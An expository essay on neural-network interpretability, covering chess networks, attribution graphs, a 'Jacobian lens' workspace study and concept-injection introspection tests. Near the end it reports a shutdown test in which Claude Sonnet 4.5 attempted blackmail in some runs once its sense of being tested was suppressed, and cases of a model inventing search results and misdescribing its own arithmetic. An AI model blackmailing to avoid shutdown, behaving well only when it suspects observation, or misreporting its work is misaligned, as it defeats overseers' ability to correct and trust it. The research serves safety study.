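In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the destination of the first move also matter, as expected. Among the other squares, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

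The network also has components called attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One number in one head controls how much information passes from the later square to the square of the first move. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 to zero together.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts something from a network's activations. It predicted the destination square of White's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not working out the moves by itself. A network can contain information that it never uses, so the probe alone could not show that Leela uses this information, but the patching experiments show that it does.

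Leela's network is still an intuition module, but in these puzzles it contains part of the grounds for its choice, including future moves that any chess player could check. An immediate answer is therefore weak evidence that a module took no intermediate steps.

The puzzles were unusually likely to require look-ahead, so the results do not show how Leela chooses a move in quieter positions. They also do not show the exact procedure it follows. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

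### Attribution graphs

The researchers could use chess squares to decide where to look in the network. Most networks have no such labels, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can address this by training a second set of components, called features, to reproduce the network's activity. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given input, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw the largest contributions as a diagram, called an attribution graph, and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original network.

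Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2025 to trace how a Claude model added 36 and 59. They also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active in the steps leading to its answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts and judged the explanations themselves, so the estimate does not show that a quarter of the model's ordinary work can be explained. Each graph also covers only one input, so a graph for 36 + 59 does not establish how the model adds two other numbers.

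### Stating what the module knows

Researchers can read a module without finding anything a chess player could use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to go further by extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, a particular combination of numbers that can be strong or weak in a given position. To find candidate concepts, they looked for directions that consistently separated positions in the lines AlphaZero's search preferred from positions in the lines it rejected.

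They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker network improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four improved.

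Four players are too few for a good estimate of how much such teaching helps, and some of the gain might have come from practice with this type of position. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a written definition of the concept. They may have acquired new intuitions that they could not fully explain, so the knowledge may have passed from one opaque module to four others. Even so, the results of Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has some knowledge that humans do not yet have but can learn.

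In 2025, the philosophers Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb proposed a method that comes closer to putting a network's contents into sentences. They treat each neuron as a reason for or against propositions such as "this image shows the digit 2". After running the network on many inputs, they calculate how strongly a neuron's activity supports each proposition. One neuron can be a reason for several propositions, which fits the fact that neurons often respond to unrelated things. When they changed a neuron's activity, the network's output moved in the direction they had predicted from these calculations.

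But someone has to supply the propositions the method uses. If a network that assesses newborn infants relied on a sign no physician had noticed, the method could describe the neurons that detect it only as reasons for familiar propositions, such as "this infant has an infection", and would not explain what those neurons respond to.

Entailer, an earlier system published by Oyvind Tafjord, Bhavana Dalvi Mishra and Peter Clark in 2022, has a language model write out its beliefs as premises. To support the answer that a penny conducts electricity, the model might write that a penny contains copper and that copper conducts electricity. Entailer then asks the same model whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows, and it can look for further premises to support any of them. It chooses the answer with the best-supported chain.

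The chain determines which answer Entailer gives, so it faithfully explains how the whole system chose that answer. It does not show how the model reached the verdict that copper conducts electricity, so each premise remains unexplained. The check is also weak, because if the model has learned something false, it will probably confirm a premise that states it.

Later systems addressed some of these problems. One let users correct a false premise and kept the correction for future questions. Another, from 2023, linked the model's beliefs in a graph and used a separate program to resolve contradictions. Both resemble Doyle's records of reasons, except that the model supplies the reasons and may leave out the ones that affected its answer.

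### The part of a model that the rest can use

In a language model, the module and the reasoner may be parts of the same network. The third aim then becomes to find out how much of its own processing the model can report or put to new uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and a shared workspace makes a small amount of information available to all of them.

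They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the activations in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> the activations in the last layer at the same or a later position t′. For each layer they calculated

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>],

which is the average effect of a small change in layer ℓ on the last layer. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, so it shows what an activation tends to make the model say in general. Multiplying a layer's activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, and then applying the model's usual step for turning the last layer into words, gives a ranked list of words. An attribution graph explains one output, whereas this "Jacobian lens" uses the same calculation for every prompt.

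For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the middle item changed the answer to match in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models evidently combine some facts without writing out the middle step.

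The patterns that the lens can identify form what the paper calls the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, meaning how much they vary from one text to another. Yet some tasks depend on it heavily. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after it |
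|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contained one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

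The results were similar for eight passages. The model must therefore have information outside the J-space about the language. It uses that information to write Spanish and to detect a French sentence, but not to name the language or look up something related to it.

Sometimes the relevant information does not appear in the J-space until the model is asked for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke each line at about the right place, but the lens showed no sign of a character count. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered correctly. A reader who checked the lens only while the model was writing would have concluded that it was not counting.

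Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, across a range of layers. With the heaviest removal, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read from the text what it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

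The 10% is a share of the variation in a model's activations, much of which reflects routine matters such as grammar, and a model can bring some information into the J-space when it needs it. The figure therefore does not mean that a model can reach only a tenth of its knowledge. But the experiments show that a model can use information well without being able to report it or apply it elsewhere at that moment. They do not show that a model can report how it obtained an item in the J-space. It might have access to "spider" but not to the steps that led there.

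### Objections to the workspace result

The most direct objection is that the patterns for "France" and "Paris" may share a general element of Frenchness. Swapping "France" for "China" might then change the capital in the answer without any two-step reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues reply that swapping the intermediate item, such as "France", works in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the first swap worked only by altering the answer, both should work at the same depth.

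Anthropic published several outside assessments alongside the paper. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds this reply convincing and reports replicating the core results on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. However, the two exchanges were about equally effective for some of his prompts. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but considers the lens a crude approximation to it that will miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

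*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an assessment by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. They see close parallels between language models and humans, including limited access to their own processing. Their examples include choice blindness in people and Claude's false description of how it adds.

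Nanda's second objection concerns using the lens to detect hidden plans. In a test scenario, an executive intends to shut down an assistant, played by Sonnet 4.5, which learns that the executive is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

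Nanda points out that the removal may have changed the model's behaviour only by stopping it from writing in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, since what it writes affects what it does next. The share of runs in which it wrote this fell from 71% to 3%. If this explanation is right, the removal need not have changed any unspoken judgement. He still expects that at least some of the effect is real.

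### Asking a model about a planted concept

To find out whether a model can report its own states, researchers need to know what those states are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests, which Anthropic first published in 2025, in which Lindsey planted known states in a model. For example, he recorded the model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

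Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In the capitals example, the model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It made the report before it had written anything that could have revealed the thought, so it wasn't drawing an inference from its own output, as a person might infer from her own sharp reply that she is annoyed. But Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that other details in their answers, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

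Several later experiments count against the possibility that adding a strong pattern simply makes a model more likely to answer yes. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), planting concepts in Gemma-3-27B did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model detected and named the planted concept, without claiming to have seen it in an image, in 34.7% of trials. It claimed to detect a concept in only 0.3% of trials where none was planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, for 23.3% of certain pairs of concepts, the model detected both a change in one direction and the exact opposite change. If the answer depended on a single direction that meant "yes", at most one of the two changes should have been detected.

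Noticing a planted concept and naming it seem to be largely separate abilities. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma has features that produce the answer "no" by default, and other features that suppress this default in response to many kinds of unusual change. Different, mostly later parts of the network produce the name. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly found that models often detect a planted concept correctly but name the wrong one. The rest of the system would then have evidence that something unusual had happened, but not of what it was.

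How informative such a report is depends on its error rates. In one set-up, Gemma detected 10.8% of planted concepts and raised no false alarms. If half of all trials contained a planted concept, a yes would make its presence almost certain, but a no would lower the probability only from 50% to about 47%. Disabling the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. A yes would then raise the probability from 50% to about 90%, and a no would lower it to about 28%.

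The researchers infer that later training taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, and that this suppressed correct reports along with false ones. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to that state. But the version of Gemma without that training claimed to notice a planted concept about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its reports were useless as evidence.

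The same change in set-up can also affect models in opposite ways. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving models a document about introspection lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's.

A model with perfect scores on these tests might still be unable to explain its ordinary answers. A planted concept is a single, unusually strong pattern, whereas an ordinary answer depends on many weaker ones. Lindsey acknowledges that these conditions are unlike anything a model encounters in training or normal use. He also has only indirect evidence that a model represents that it is having a thought, rather than just putting the thought into words.

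### When a correct description is incomplete

Leela's network sometimes misses a checkmate two moves away, even though early studies suggest that it looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found a reason by checking which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move.

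The network's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, representing future moves that affected the output much as before. But the late layers favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this bias, the network found the right move in 71.7% of them. The description of the look-ahead was true but left out the bias towards safe play, which determined the verdict.

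The network's own scores could also have been used to correct many of these mistakes. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave a better score to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move it chose. It produces those scores only if something else, such as a search, runs it on each new position. A reasoner that does this can recover knowledge that the module has but does not use in its first answer.

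Researchers can test whether a description is complete enough by using it in place of the module. Suppose they turned the neonatal nurse's impressions into a checklist that detected 80% of infections, while she detected 90% with the same rate of false alarms. The checklist must have left out something she uses. If both detected 90%, the checklist might still miss rare infections that she would catch, and researchers would need a very large number of cases to find the difference. People often want a short description because they can understand it, but a module's accuracy may come from thousands of small adjustments that a short description has to leave out.

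The Jacobian lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, so "prompt injection" (text planted to manipulate a model) appears as two separate items. If the lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that checking the J-space is enough to rule out harmful plans. A plan might have no single-word name, or the behaviour might be so well practised that it no longer needs the J-space.

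Nanda answers, in the same collection of assessments, that an incomplete method can still suggest explanations for people to test in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic, it ignored them in its reply and made up others. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggested that it ignored them because it suspected they were fake. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. An inspector who found such words in a delivery planner would also know what to investigate, but would learn much less from finding nothing suspicious, since a planner with a well-practised harmful aim could look the same.
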